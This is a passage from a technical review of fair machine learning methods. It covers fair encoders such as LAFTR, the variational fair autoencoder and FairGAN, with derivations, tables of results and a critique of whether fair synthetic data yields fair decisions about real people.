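When L_z is zero, men and women have the same average predicted score. But Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* that equal averages can hide large differences. Suppose 40 of 100 men belong entirely to prototype A and 60 entirely to prototype B, while every woman belongs 40% to A and 60% to B. If A has a score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.2, both groups average 0.44, but a firm that hires everyone above 0.5 will still hire 40 men and no women. Anyone who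 sees the encodings can also tell the women from the men.

In 2013, Zemel and colleagues compared their encoder with massaging and with a logistic regression that penalised discrimination, using the Adult data, the German credit data and the hospital records of 147,473 patients. Their encoder reached very low parity gaps on all three datasets while keeping accuracy fairly high. On the Adult data, with sex as S, women's and men's average probabilities of being assigned to any given prototype differed by at most 0.0027, though this is again a comparison of averages.

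They also tested the encodings on a second task. They removed age from the Adult features, trained the encoder to predict income, and then trained a linear model to predict age from the encodings. Compared with a linear model using the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the parity gap fell by more than 97%.

The encoder was also meant to promote individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. *Learning Fair Representations* measures this by comparing each person's prediction with those of the most similar people in the dataset, and the encoder did better than the other methods on all three datasets. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the design helps because people who share a prototype look the same to the classifier, so it treats them alike.

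### An adversary that guesses S

Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replace the prototypes with neural networks and the comparison of averages with an opponent. An encoder produces Z, a decoder rebuilds X from it, a predictor estimates Y from it, and an adversary guesses S from it. The loss is

L = αC + βD + γE.

C is the squared error of the rebuilt record, and E is the predictor's error. D is the average log probability the adversary assigns to each person's true group, so it rises as the adversary improves. The encoder could make the adversary useless by giving everyone the same Z, but C and E would then be large.

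Training alternates between adjusting the adversary to raise D on one small batch of records and adjusting the other three networks to lower L on the next. The encoder gets only a weak signal about how to change when the adversary guesses too well, and an uninformative one when it guesses badly. Edwards and Storkey sometimes got better results by pausing the adversary when its accuracy passed about 90% and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below about 60%. They had no proof that the procedure would converge.

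Edwards and Storkey's main experiment compared this design with Zemel's on the Adult data and on the records of about 100,000 US hospital patients with diabetes. For the patients, Y was readmission to hospital and S was whether the patient was white. They tried 100 random settings of each method on each of five splits of the data. They scored the results as accuracy minus t times the parity gap, with t running from 0, where only accuracy counts, to 3. The adversarial encoder had the higher average score at every value of t on both datasets, and the advantage was statistically significant over most of the range. On the Adult data, giving the adversary more weight relative to the predictor reduced the parity gap up to a point and then made little difference.

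The predictor in these tests was a logistic regression trained jointly with the encoder, so the results provide little evidence about what would happen if a vendor received the encodings and fitted a different kind of classifier.

### Matching the groups' distributions

The variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues, also from 2015, uses a variational autoencoder instead of an adversary. The encoder gives each person a distribution of possible representations and draws Z at random from it. Training pulls these distributions towards one standard bell curve, so Z tends to hold only information that the decoder needs to rebuild the record. The decoder receives S separately, so Z does not have to contain it.

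If S and Y are correlated, an encoder that drops everything related to S may also drop what predicts Y. Louizos and colleagues therefore add a second layer of hidden variables that ties Z to Y. Because this can let information about S back into Z, they also penalise the maximum mean discrepancy between the two groups' representations.

This measure compares the averages of many functions of Z. Two groups may have the same average for each number in Z but different averages for its square, or for the product of two numbers. In the prototype example, men and women have the same average probability for prototype A, 0.4, but the average squared probability is 0.4 for men, whose values are all 0 or 1, and 0.16 for women. If two groups agree on all such averages, their distributions are the same and the discrepancy is zero. Louizos and colleagues use 500 randomly chosen wave-shaped functions to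 save computing time. One optimiser trains the encoder, decoder and predictor together on the combined loss.

Of the methods Louizos and colleagues tried on the Adult data, Zemel's encoder gave the highest accuracy and the smallest parity gap. But a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, could still recover S from its encodings. Louizos and colleagues judged their own encoder the best at removing S while keeping most of what predicted income. The discrepancy penalty also considerably reduced their encoder's parity gap. The hospital data were less informative because only 15% of patients were admitted, and every classifier seemed to predict "not admitted" for everyone.

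Their clearest figures come from photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, with the direction as S and the person's identity as Y. A linear classifier identified the direction with 96% accuracy from the original images and 57% from the encodings, still far above the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy on identity rose from 78% to 85%. Removing S helped because the lighting is unrelated to the person's identity. In data about loans or jobs, S and Y are usually related, and hiding S tends to reduce accuracy in predicting Y.

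### An adversary for each definition of fairness

All of these encoders aim at demographic parity. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, adapt the adversary's loss to other definitions too. Their method, LAFTR, has the same four networks as Edwards and Storkey's and a loss of the same form:

L = α L_C + β L_Dec + γ L_Adv.

L_C is the classifier's error and L_Dec is the decoder's. In Madras and colleagues' framing, the classifier represents an indifferent vendor, who cares only about accuracy, and the adversary represents a vendor who wants to discriminate. If even the vendor who wants to discriminate can barely do so using Z, the indifferent vendor will not do so by accident.

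For demographic parity, the adversary's score is

L_Adv = 1 − (its average error on men + its average error on women).

This equals one minus twice the balanced error rate. The best possible adversary's score is therefore the total variation distance d from the theorem of del Barrio and colleagues, but measured on Z instead of X, and it limits the parity gap in the same way.

Averaging within each group matters when one group is small, as in this example adapted from Madras and colleagues. Of 100 people, 95 are men and five are women. Z is 1 for three of the men and two of the women, and 0 for everyone else. An adversary trained with Edwards and Storkey's loss estimates a 40% chance that someone with Z = 1 is a woman, so it predicts "man" for everybody, as it would without Z. But a firm that hired everyone with Z = 1 would take 3% of the men and 40% of the women, a parity gap of 0.37. LAFTR's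 adversary scores best by predicting "woman" whenever Z = 1, and its score equals that gap.

For equalised odds, the adversary also receives Y, and the loss averages its errors separately within each of the four combinations of S and Y. Only differences between men and women with the same outcome can then help the adversary predict S. For equal opportunity, the loss counts only people with one of the two outcomes.

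Training alternates between one step that improves the encoder, decoder and classifier with the adversary fixed, and one step that improves the adversary with the others fixed. Madras and colleagues then keep only the encoder, frozen. They train a new classifier on its output for fresh data, with no fairness requirement, and test it on held-out people. This test is closer to a vendor's situation than the tests of 2015.

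They trained encoders with each of the three losses on the Adult data, with sex as S, and plotted accuracy against each of the three gaps. Where the gap was small, the encoder trained for that definition usually had the highest accuracy. Elsewhere the results were uneven, which they attribute to the instability of adversarial training.

### LAFTR on new tasks

Madras and colleagues also tested LAFTR on tasks the encoder had not been trained for, using insurance claims and physicians' records for more than 60,000 patients. During the encoder's training, Y was whether the patient's Charlson index was above zero, which indicates a risk of dying within several years, and S was whether the patient was over 70. They then trained ten new classifiers on the encodings, each to predict whether a patient had filed a claim for a particular type of medical condition.

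For this experiment they switched off LAFTR's own classifier and relied on the decoder to keep the encodings informative. Without the decoder, the adversary would have removed everything irrelevant to the Charlson index, including information the new tasks needed.

The table gives the average equalised odds gap over the ten tasks, calculated from each task's published results. The gap is the difference between the age groups' false positive rates plus the difference between their false negative rates. The last column gives the accuracy of a separate network that guessed the patient's age group from the encodings. Always guessing the larger group would give an accuracy of about 0.74.

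| What the new classifiers used | Average gap | Accuracy of guessing age group |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.261 | – |
| Encoding from an ordinary network | 0.244 | 0.787 |
| Encoding from a network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.232 | 0.784 |
| Encoding whose adversary saw only predictions and outcomes | 0.249 | 0.787 |
| LAFTR | 0.158 | 0.761 |

LAFTR was the fairest on seven of the ten tasks and lost only slightly more accuracy than the other encoders. Madras and colleagues report an average fairness improvement of about 20% over the original data, though their figures for the separate tasks suggest closer to 40%. The two middle methods were trained to predict the Charlson index fairly, but this did little to remove bias from their representations, and on new tasks they were barely fairer than an ordinary network.

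LAFTR's success on these ten tasks is empirical, and theory does not guarantee it for others. The adversary compared old and young patients who had the same Charlson outcome, which does not ensure equal error rates among patients with the same kind of claim. On one task the gap was still 0.44.

### The case for dropping the adversary

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, argue that the adversary is unnecessary and sometimes harmful. They aim to reduce the mutual information I(Z; S) between the representation Z and the protected attribute S, which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S and is zero only if the two are independent. An adversary shows only how much information about S one particular network has found in Z. If that network is weak or poorly trained, it underestimates the true amount, and the encoder learns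 from a misleading signal.

Moyer and colleagues instead derive an upper limit on I(Z; S), which training can push down directly. Because their encoder computes Z from X alone,

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S).

The last term is the information that Z gives about X to someone who already knows S. It equals H(X | S) − H(X | Z, S), where H stands for the remaining uncertainty. A decoder that rebuilds X from Z and S has an average error, measured in logarithms, of at least H(X | Z, S). Therefore

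I(Z; S) ≤ I(Z; X) + (decoder's error) − H(X | S).

H(X | S) is a fixed property of the data, so training only has to reduce the other two terms. Reducing the first means keeping as little information about X in Z as possible, while reducing the second means keeping enough for a good reconstruction. Because the decoder also receives S, Z can lose information about S without making the reconstruction worse. A single optimiser trains the encoder and decoder, along with a predictor of Y if there is one.

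To compare encoders, they trained new networks to guess S after the encoders were finished. These are the results on the Adult data, including an adversarial encoder that Xie and colleagues had proposed in 2017:

| Encoder | Accuracy of guessing sex | Accuracy of predicting income |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the commoner answer) | 0.675 | 0.752 |
| Variational fair autoencoder | 0.882 | 0.842 |
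| Xie and colleagues | 0.888 | 0.831 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 0.776 | 0.842 |

The encoder without an adversary hid sex better than the other two with no loss of accuracy, but a network could still predict sex far better than chance. On the much smaller German credit data, the methods performed roughly equally.

Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce Xie and colleagues' good results. The adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted S poorly, but a newly trained one predicted it easily. They did reproduce the figures of Louizos and colleagues, who had tested with logistic regression, a weaker classifier. Moyer and colleagues accept that an ideal adversary would do as well as their own method and that adversaries may be easier to train in some cases. They object on practical grounds that an adversary adds a second optimisation problem, and that nobody knows whether it has been solved.

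### Several protected attributes at once

All of these designs require the owner to choose S before training. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) describes a variational autoencoder that lets the user choose after training. It divides the representation into one number for each protected attribute and a remainder for everything else. A user worried about sex discrimination deletes the number for sex, and a user who wants to protect black women over 60 deletes the numbers for race, sex and age.

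Training balances four terms:

- a reward for rebuilding the features from the whole representation;
- a reward, with weight α, for predicting each attribute from its own number;
- a penalty, with weight γ, for any dependence between the parts;
- the usual pull of a variational autoencoder towards a standard distribution.

Another network measures the dependence by learning to distinguish real representations from ones made by shuffling the parts between people. If it cannot distinguish them, the parts are independent. This network trains alongside the encoder, so the design still includes an adversary, but the adversary does not predict S.

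Creager and colleagues first tested the method on artificial images in which an object's shape was correlated with its horizontal position. When shape was S and position was Y, deleting the number for shape removed almost all of the parity gap and hardly affected accuracy. None of the comparison methods reduced the gap by more than about 0.05.

The method had more difficulty with real data. On statistics for 1,994 US communities, where the protected attributes were correlated, it was not the best method for every combination of attributes. On CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, it achieved a good balance for many subgroups, but for some it found no setting with a low gap. Creager and colleagues concede that none of the models they tested performed robustly across all subgroups.

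A later experiment on CelebA suggests one reason. In *README*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2020) used sex as S and the label "attractive" as Y. The removable part predicted attractiveness with 67.4% accuracy, against 62.7% for the part that the user keeps, which also predicted sex with 69.1% accuracy. Deletion therefore discarded much of the useful information and left some of the information about sex.

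Park and colleagues instead divide the representation into three parts, one for Y, one for S and one for information related to both. They discard the part for S, and a small adversarial network removes S from the shared part. Their method had an equal opportunity gap of 1.3 percentage points and an accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 17.7 points and 62.7% for the encoder of Creager and colleagues, and 27.2 points and 70.6% for an ordinary variational autoencoder. But training the encoder requires Y, which makes the method less suitable for an owner who doesn't know what the data will be used for.

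### Encoders in 2026

Recent work has kept the 2013 goal but changed how encoders remove S and when the user has to specify it. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) removes the differences between groups by projection. It passes Z through many random cosine functions, keeps a running average of the results for each group, and finds the directions in which these averages differ. It then removes those directions from everyone's representation. Two groups have only one such direction, and the four combinations of two sexes and two races have at most three.

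The random functions are the same kind Louizos and colleagues used to estimate the maximum mean discrepancy. Their penalty discourages a difference between the groups' averages, but training may leave some of it in place if that improves accuracy, whereas the projection removes it completely. Two groups with equal averages can still differ in the spread of their values, so more complex versions of the method remove those differences too.

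Many earlier projection methods guarantee only that a certain class of model, such as linear classifiers, will fail to predict S. Mogharabin and colleagues prove a broader independence between the cleaned representation and S, but it covers only differences captured by the averages they chose, and the strongest version assumes a particular model of how group membership alters the data. The method works inside any network with an intermediate representation, and they tested it on tables, text and images.

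Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, keep the adversary but train it only once for all later tasks. A tabular foundation model is a network already trained on a huge number of tables. Given some labelled records from a new table, it predicts the outcomes of other records without further training. A bank using their model, FairTFM, can mark sex as the protected attribute in the labelled records, while another user can mark age. The model then hides the marked attribute in that task.

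Kenfack and colleagues train the model on artificial tables, picking a random column as the protected attribute S each time. One part of the network predicts the label Y and another predicts S. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gradient that passes from the S-predictor to the shared encoder. Each training step therefore improves the S-predictor while making S harder to predict from the encoding, so the two don't need to be trained in alternation.

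They tested the model on 132 tasks. Of these, 120 came from the 2018 American Community Survey and covered five outcomes, three protected attributes and eight states. The model's fairness measures were 32–75% better than those of the strongest ordinary foundation model, and its accuracy was 2–11% lower. The balance between fairness and accuracy depends on a weight fixed during the original training, so a bank that wants a different balance needs another version of the model.

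### Encodings compared with synthetic records

An encoding is a list of numbers that don't correspond to named attributes, so a statistics office can't publish it as a table of ages and incomes, and a loan officer can't check it for errors or use it to explain a refusal. Zemel's prototypes are a partial exception because each one is a point in the original feature space. Edwards and Storkey came closer to readable output in a second experiment, which removed text from photographs of faces. The adversary took the rebuilt image as input instead of Z, so the cleaned result was itself a picture. Synthetic data go further and keep all the columns of the original records.

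An organisation that trains a classifier on encodings must also have every new applicant's record encoded. The data owner can do this as a service for as long as anyone uses the classifier, or it can hand over the encoder. A vendor who has both the encoder and the applicants' original records can ignore the encoder and use the records directly. If the owner retrains the encoder, the encodings change meaning, and every classifier that depends on them must be retrained too.

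Some encoders need S for each new applicant. Louizos and colleagues supply it to the encoder, as Madras and colleagues do in their experiments, and Zemel's encoder uses it to choose between the two groups' feature weights. The encoders of Edwards and Storkey, Moyer and colleagues, and Creager and colleagues use only X after training, as do both methods from 2026.

Running the encoder on each new applicant's data is inconvenient, but it filters proxies for sex or race the same way it did in the training data. A classifier trained on synthetic records instead takes the real application form with all of those proxies still in it.

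## How FairGAN generates data

FairGAN applies the adversary used in fair encoders, such as Edwards and Storkey's, to complete records instead of encodings. Xu and Zhang train a network to predict S from a synthetic person's features and outcome, and adjust the generator to make the network's predictions less accurate. The output is a table with the original columns, so anyone can read it and train any classifier on it.

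### From random numbers to a record

To make one record, FairGAN first draws a value of S, with each value as likely as it is in the real data. It then draws a list of random numbers, z. The generator takes S and z and produces features and an outcome for a person of that sex.

Categories such as occupation make the generator harder to train. The generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how the discriminator's estimate would change if each number in the record changed slightly. An occupation cannot change slightly, and if the program rounded the generator's output to the nearest category, a small change in the output would usually leave the category the same, so the gradient would be zero.

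Choi, Biswal and colleagues (2017) had introduced medGAN, which solved this problem for medical records made up of diagnosis and medication codes, in *Generating Multi-label Discrete Patient Records using Generative Adversarial Networks*. medGAN first trains an autoencoder on the real records. The generator then produces a representation, a list of continuous numbers, which the decoder turns into a record. During training the discriminator receives the decoder's raw output, such as 0.93 for a code, instead of rounded values, because Choi and colleagues got better results that way.

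FairGAN uses this design and adds S to the generator's input. The decoder was trained on biased records, so Xu and Zhang keep training it along with the generator.

### Two discriminators

The first discriminator, D₁, receives a record's features, outcome and S, and estimates the probability that the record is real. The second, D₂, receives the features and outcome of a synthetic person, without S, and estimates the probability that the person is a man. The objective combines the two:

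V = V₁ + λV₂, where

V₁ = E_real[log D₁(x, y, s)] + E_synthetic[log(1 − D₁(x, y, s))]

V₂ = E_synthetic men[log D₂(x, y)] + E_synthetic women[log(1 − D₂(x, y))].

E stands for an average over the records named. Both parts are high when the discriminators classify records accurately, so training adjusts the discriminators to raise V and the generator to lower it. The user chooses λ, which sets how much fairness counts relative to realism.

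Because D₁ receives S, lowering V₁ makes synthetic women resemble real women and synthetic men resemble real men. Lowering V₂ makes synthetic women and synthetic men resemble each other.

Training has three stages:

1. The program trains the autoencoder on the real records for 200 epochs, or passes through the data.
2. It trains the generator against D₁ alone for 2,000 epochs.
3. It trains the generator against both discriminators for another 2,000 epochs.

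Each round of the last stage starts with a batch of real records and a batch of synthetic ones. The program updates D₁ to tell them apart better, then updates the generator and decoder to make D₁ less accurate. Next it generates one batch of records for men and one for women, updates D₂ on them, and updates the generator and decoder to make D₂ less accurate. The published algorithm omits λ from this last update, although the objective requires it.

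### What the training minimises

Xu and Zhang analyse the objective by asking what the best possible discriminators would do against a fixed generator. Take one kind of record, and let a be its probability in the real data and b its probability in the synthetic data. It contributes a log D₁ + b log(1 − D₁) to V₁. The derivative, a/D₁ − b/(1 − D₁), is zero when D₁ = a/(a + b). The same argument applies to D₂, so the best discriminators are

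D₁(x, y, s) = P_data(x, y, s) / [P_data(x, y, s) + P_G(x, y, s)]

D₂(x, y) = P_G(x, y | man) / [P_G(x, y | man) + P_G(x, y | woman)],

where P_data is the distribution of the real records and P_G that of the generated ones. In the hiring file, for example, hired women make up 10% of the records. If they made up 16% of the synthetic records, the best D₁, going by sex and outcome alone, would give each hired woman a probability of 0.10/0.26, or about 0.38, of being real.

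The next step is to put these discriminators back into V. The result contains the Jensen-Shannon divergence, or JSD, which measures how far apart two distributions P and Q are by comparing each with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ E_P[log(P/M)] + ½ E_Q[log(Q/M)].

It is zero when P and Q are the same and log 2 when they have no overlap. The best D₁ equals ½ × P_data/M, so its logarithm is log(P_data/M) − log 2. The second term of V₁ has the same form. Together they give V₁ = 2 JSD − log 4, and V₂ works out in the same way. The generator therefore minimises

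−(1 + λ) log 4 + 2 JSD(P_data(x, y, s) ‖ P_G(x, y, s)) + 2λ JSD(P_G(x, y | man) ‖ P_G(x, y | woman)).

Xu and Zhang incorrectly print the constant as −(2 + λ) log 4, but a constant does not affect which generator gives the lowest value. The conference version, which the University of Arkansas (2018) announced as a six-page short paper, does not include this theory.

The first divergence is zero only if synthetic women have the same distribution as real women, and synthetic men have the same distribution as real men. The second is zero only if synthetic women and synthetic men have the same distribution. Both can be zero only if real women and men already have the same distribution, in which case there is nothing to correct. With biased data, training the generator therefore involves a tradeoff between the two divergences.

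FairGAN's training may not reach the best compromise that Xu and Zhang argue exists. They reason from the divergence being convex, which is true for the distributions themselves. But training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and the objective is not convex in those weights.

### How much of the gap should remain

Xu and Zhang do not calculate where the compromise lies, so the following estimate is this reference's own. It considers only outcomes and assumes that the two groups' rates are not far apart. The divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with rates p and q is then about (p − q)² / [8m(1 − m)], where m is a typical rate.

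Let w₁ and w₀ be the shares of men and women, r₁ and r₀ their positive rates in the real data, and g₁ and g₀ their rates in the synthetic data. The generator keeps the real shares of men and women, so the first divergence is an average of the men's and the women's divergences, weighted by those shares. Leaving out the common factor, the generator minimises

w₁(g₁ − r₁)² + w₀(g₀ − r₀)² + λ(g₁ − g₀)².

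Setting the derivatives for g₁ and g₀ to zero gives

g₁ − g₀ = (r₁ − r₀) × w₁w₀ / (w₁w₀ + λ).

With equal groups and λ = 1, the factor is 0.25/1.25, so one fifth of the gap remains. In the hiring file, the gap would fall from 0.30 to 0.06, with 38% of synthetic men and 32% of synthetic women hired. Solving the problem for outcomes without the small-difference assumption gives about 37% and 31%, so the assumption has little effect on the result here. A larger λ reduces the gap further but never closes it. At λ = 4, about 6% of the original gap would remain.

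In the Adult data, men make up 66.9% of the records, according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). The product w₁w₀ is then 0.221, and at λ = 1 the factor is 0.18. The estimated gap therefore falls from 0.1989 to 0.036. Xu and Zhang measured an average gap of 0.0411 over five synthetic datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.0295. This is close to the estimate, but with such a large standard deviation the match could be luck.

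The estimate ignores the features, which D₂ also receives. If the groups differed only slightly, the same algebra would shrink every difference between them by the same factor, including those in the features. But men and women in the Adult data differ a great deal. A linear classifier that predicts sex has a balanced error rate of 0.1538 on the real records, which is 0.346 better than a coin toss, and 0.3862 on FairGAN's records, which is 0.114 better. About a third of the classifier's advantage remains, whereas the estimate would leave 18%. The estimate also assumes that training finds the best compromise.

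D₁ receives fewer records from the smaller group, so making those records less realistic adds less to the generator's loss. In the estimate, the women's rate moves by w₁ times the total reduction in the gap, and the men's by only w₀ times. For the Adult data, the women's rate in the synthetic data would move about twice as far from its real value as the men's.

Xu and Zhang's figures are consistent with this. They measured the Euclidean distance between the lists of probabilities for the real and synthetic data. For women, the distance rose from 0.0166 with an ordinary GAN to 0.0176 with FairGAN, an increase of at least twice the standard deviation between datasets. For men, it rose from 0.0108 to 0.0111, which is about the same size as the standard deviation for men.

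### Two naive variants

Xu and Zhang compare FairGAN with two simpler designs that also produce data with almost no parity gap. The first, described earlier, assigns sex at random to the output of an ordinary GAN.

The second keeps both discriminators but withholds S from D₁. A synthetic woman then only has to resemble some real person, who may be a man. This removes the conflict between the two goals, and both divergences can reach zero. At that point,

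P_G(x, y | man) = P_G(x, y | woman) = ½ [P_data(x, y | man) + P_data(x, y | woman)].

In the hiring file, 35% of synthetic men and 35% of synthetic women would be hired, but half of the women would have applications typical of men, and half of the men would have applications typical of women. The gender label would therefore be unrelated to the rest of the record. On the Adult data, the parity gap in these synthetic records was 0.0062. A linear classifier trained on them had a gap of 0.0073 on synthetic records and 0.1579 on real ones.

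Both variants fail on real people because, like shuffling the sex column, they preserve the real link between features and outcomes. A classifier trained without S therefore still learns the patterns in the original data.

Xu and Zhang illustrate the difference with one invented feature. In the real data, its values cluster around 1 in one group and around 3 in the other. Both naive variants give each group the overall distribution, with both clusters. FairGAN gives each group a distribution close to a single bell curve, and the two curves have similar averages. They conclude that FairGAN's features no longer reveal the real S and that a classifier trained on them will be fair to real people. However, real applicants' features still reveal S.

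The compromise in the estimate above keeps the overall hiring rate at 35% whatever λ is. If it is extended to features and outcomes together, it leaves their distribution unchanged when men and women are pooled, just as the first naive variant does. A classifier trained without S would then learn the same rule from the pooled data as from the real data. FairGAN did much better than this in the Adult experiment, so its advantage must come from something the estimate leaves out, either the large differences between the groups or the imperfect training of the networks. Xu and Zhang's theory does not establish which.

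### Results on the Adult data

The experiment used the Adult dataset with sex as S. Xu and Zhang give its size as 48,842 records, but their parity gap of 0.1989 probably comes from a smaller version. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) reports that 9,918 of 32,650 men and 1,769 of 16,192 women in the full file had high incomes, which gives a gap of 0.1945. *FairFinGAN* (Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 45,222 records after cleaning and reports the same gap of 0.1989.

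Xu and Zhang encoded all the attributes as 57 binary values. In the raw file, native country has 41 categories and education has 16, which would already take up all 57. They must therefore have merged or dropped some categories, but they do not explain how. They present FairGAN as a method for both numerical and categorical data, but in this experiment they treated even age and working hours as categories.

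They generated five datasets with each method, each the same size as the real one, and set λ to 1 for FairGAN. They then trained three kinds of classifier without S: a linear support vector machine, a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries, and a decision tree at most five levels deep. The table gives the classifiers' average parity gaps on real people, with standard deviations.

| Training data | Linear | Curved | Decision tree |
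|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.1784 | 0.1788 | 0.1547 |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.1712 ± 0.0062 | 0.1623 ± 0.0050 | 0.1640 ± 0.0077 |
| First naive variant | 0.1580 ± 0.0076 | 0.1602 ± 0.0053 | 0.1506 ± 0.0070 |
| Second naive variant | 0.1579 ± 0.0079 | 0.1603 ± 0.0087 | 0.1588 ± 0.0264 |
| FairGAN | 0.0461 ± 0.0424 | 0.0526 ± 0.0353 | 0.0754 ± 0.0641 |

FairGAN had by far the smallest average gap with every classifier. It removed about three quarters of the linear classifier's gap and half of the decision tree's.

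The linear classifier's accuracy was 0.8469 with real training data, 0.8363 with data from the ordinary GAN and 0.8217 with FairGAN's data. (The conference version prints the first figure as 0.8649, probably because two digits were swapped.) Accuracy fell by about 0.011 when synthetic data replaced real data and by about another 0.015 when the synthetic data was also made fair, for a total loss of about 0.025. About 75% of people in the dataset have low incomes, so a classifier that predicted a low income for everyone would have an accuracy of about 0.75. The linear classifier's improvement over that baseline was about a quarter smaller with FairGAN's data than with real data.

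Xu and Zhang also varied λ from 0 to 2. As λ rose, the linear classifier's gap on real people shrank and its accuracy fell slightly. The distance between the real and synthetic data hardly changed.

The FairGAN paper does not state whether the generator's training data included the test records. If it did, the accuracy figures for all the synthetic datasets may be somewhat too high.

### Variation between datasets

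The linear classifier's standard deviation of 0.0424 is almost as large as its average gap. With only five datasets, a standard 95% interval for the average runs from about −0.01 to 0.10. This is well below the original 0.1784, so the gap clearly shrank, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. For the decision tree, the interval runs from about 0 to 0.155, and its upper end just reaches the gap with real training data.

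The parity gap in the records FairGAN generated had a standard deviation of 0.0295, compared with 0.0026 for the ordinary GAN. Sampling explains little of FairGAN's variation, because two random samples of 48,842 people from the same population would typically have parity gaps within about 0.01 of each other. Most of the variation must therefore come from training, which can reach noticeably different compromises with the same data and λ.

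A publisher releases only one dataset, which might be worse than the average of the five. To choose well, it would have to train a classifier on each candidate and measure the gap on real people. Even then, the result may not hold for another classifier. In their 2019 paper on a successor, FairGAN+, Xu and Zhang trained logistic regression on FairGAN data with the same reported statistics and found an average gap of 0.0901 on real people, about twice that of the linear support vector machine.

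Such variation also complicates comparisons between generators. For *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) trained ten generators with and without fairness mechanisms, in 2,640 runs. They found that changing the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, could alter the parity gap about as much as the fairness mechanisms did. They therefore compared each run that used a mechanism with one that had the same seed and settings but no mechanism, whereas Xu and Zhang compared only averages.

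### A linear test for leakage

Xu and Zhang describe the disparate impact in FairGAN's data as small because the balanced error rate rose from 0.1538 to 0.3862. This is a large improvement, but 0.3862 is still well below 0.5. For a classifier that accepts 20% of women, Feldman and colleagues' certificate would require a rate above 0.475.

The theorem of del Barrio and colleagues relates the remaining leakage to the largest parity gap a classifier could have. If no classifier could guess sex from the synthetic features with a balanced error rate below 0.3862, the largest possible parity gap for a classifier using only those features would be 1 − 2 × 0.3862 = 0.228. That is larger than the gap of 0.1989 in the original outcomes. A classifier trained to predict income may stay well below this limit, but the synthetic features do not guarantee that it will.

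The true limit may be higher still, because Xu and Zhang used only a linear support vector machine to guess sex. Such a classifier adds up evidence from separate columns and can miss patterns in their combinations. Suppose the synthetic women worked longer hours than the men in one occupation and shorter hours in another. A decision tree could use this pattern, but a linear classifier would need a column for the combination. Moyer and colleagues had found the same weakness in tests of fair encoders, where a neural network recovered much more about S than logistic regression did. D₂ is itself a neural network trained to guess S, but Xu and Zhang do not report its accuracy or that of a new network trained on the finished data.

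### No comparison with earlier methods

All the methods in the experiment are GANs. Xu and Zhang left out massaging and similar methods because these do not remove disparate impact, and Feldman's repair because it works only on numerical attributes. Neither reason would have prevented a comparison. Massaging leaves the proxies in place, but it can still reduce a classifier's parity gap on real people, the measure that Xu and Zhang call the meaningful one in practice. Feldman and colleagues had already tested their repair on the Adult data by dropping the columns whose values have no order.

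Results from 2012 suggest that FairGAN might not have outperformed preferential sampling. Kamiran and Calders used that method to reduce a decision tree's gap on the Adult data from 0.165 to 0.033, while its accuracy fell by 1.75 percentage points. With FairGAN's data, the decision tree's gap fell from 0.155 to 0.075 and its accuracy by 1.96 points. The trees and data preparation differed, so these figures do not establish which method is better. Xu and Zhang also omitted the fair encoders from their comparison, several of which handled categorical data, and left a thorough comparison with pre-processing methods for future work.

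## Whether fair data leads to fair decisions about real people

The case for publishing fair synthetic data rests on the inference that a classifier trained on fair data will be fair. Xu and Zhang draw this inference for FairGAN, although the classifier will receive real applicants' features, which FairGAN has not changed.

### A counterexample

This reference's own counterexample uses the invented feature x from Xu and Zhang's illustration, which follows a bell curve centred on 1 in one group and on 3 in the other. Here the first group is women, the second is men, and the stated spread of 0.5 is assumed to be a standard deviation. If a generator produces records in which x follows a single bell curve centred on 2 for both groups, and the outcome is positive whenever x is above 2, then half of the synthetic women and half of the synthetic men have the positive outcome, so the parity gap is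 zero. Nobody can guess sex from x better than chance, so the balanced error rate is 0.5. The dataset passes every fairness test described so far that uses only the synthetic records.

A classifier trained on these records learns to accept everyone with x above 2. Among real people, 2 is two standard deviations above the women's average and two below the men's. The classifier therefore accepts about 2% of real women and 98% of real men, a gap of 0.95. (If 0.5 is the variance rather than the standard deviation, the figures are 8% and 92%.) No rule based on x could produce a larger gap, because a cut at 2 is also the best way to guess a real person's sex from x.

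The outcome changes if the firm also transforms its applicants' data, a step that generating synthetic data does not include. Feldman and colleagues' repair would add 1 to each woman's x and subtract 1 from each man's, and the same cutoff would then accept half of each group.

### Why FairGAN's gap fell on the Adult data

On the Adult income data, training a linear classifier on FairGAN's records instead of real ones cut its gap on real people from 0.178 to 0.046. The classifier in the counterexample has to use the only feature available, but the Adult data have many features, and the gap depends on which ones the classifier relies on.

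If the outcome in the synthetic records depended mostly on education and hardly at all on the column that distinguishes husbands from wives, a classifier trained on them would give that column little weight. Its decisions about real people would then depend less on sex, even though the column still reveals it. FairGAN's training may have weakened the link between such columns and the outcome, but its objective does not require this. The second discriminator only compares synthetic men with synthetic women, and in the counterexample the two groups are identical.

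Xu and Zhang's own figures show that tests on synthetic records are too favourable. The table gives the average gaps for classifiers trained on FairGAN's data, with standard deviations over five datasets.

| Classifier | Tested on synthetic records | Tested on real people |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.037 ± 0.019 | 0.046 ± 0.042 |
| Curved boundary | 0.035 ± 0.021 | 0.053 ± 0.035 |
| Decision tree | 0.054 ± 0.021 | 0.075 ± 0.064 |

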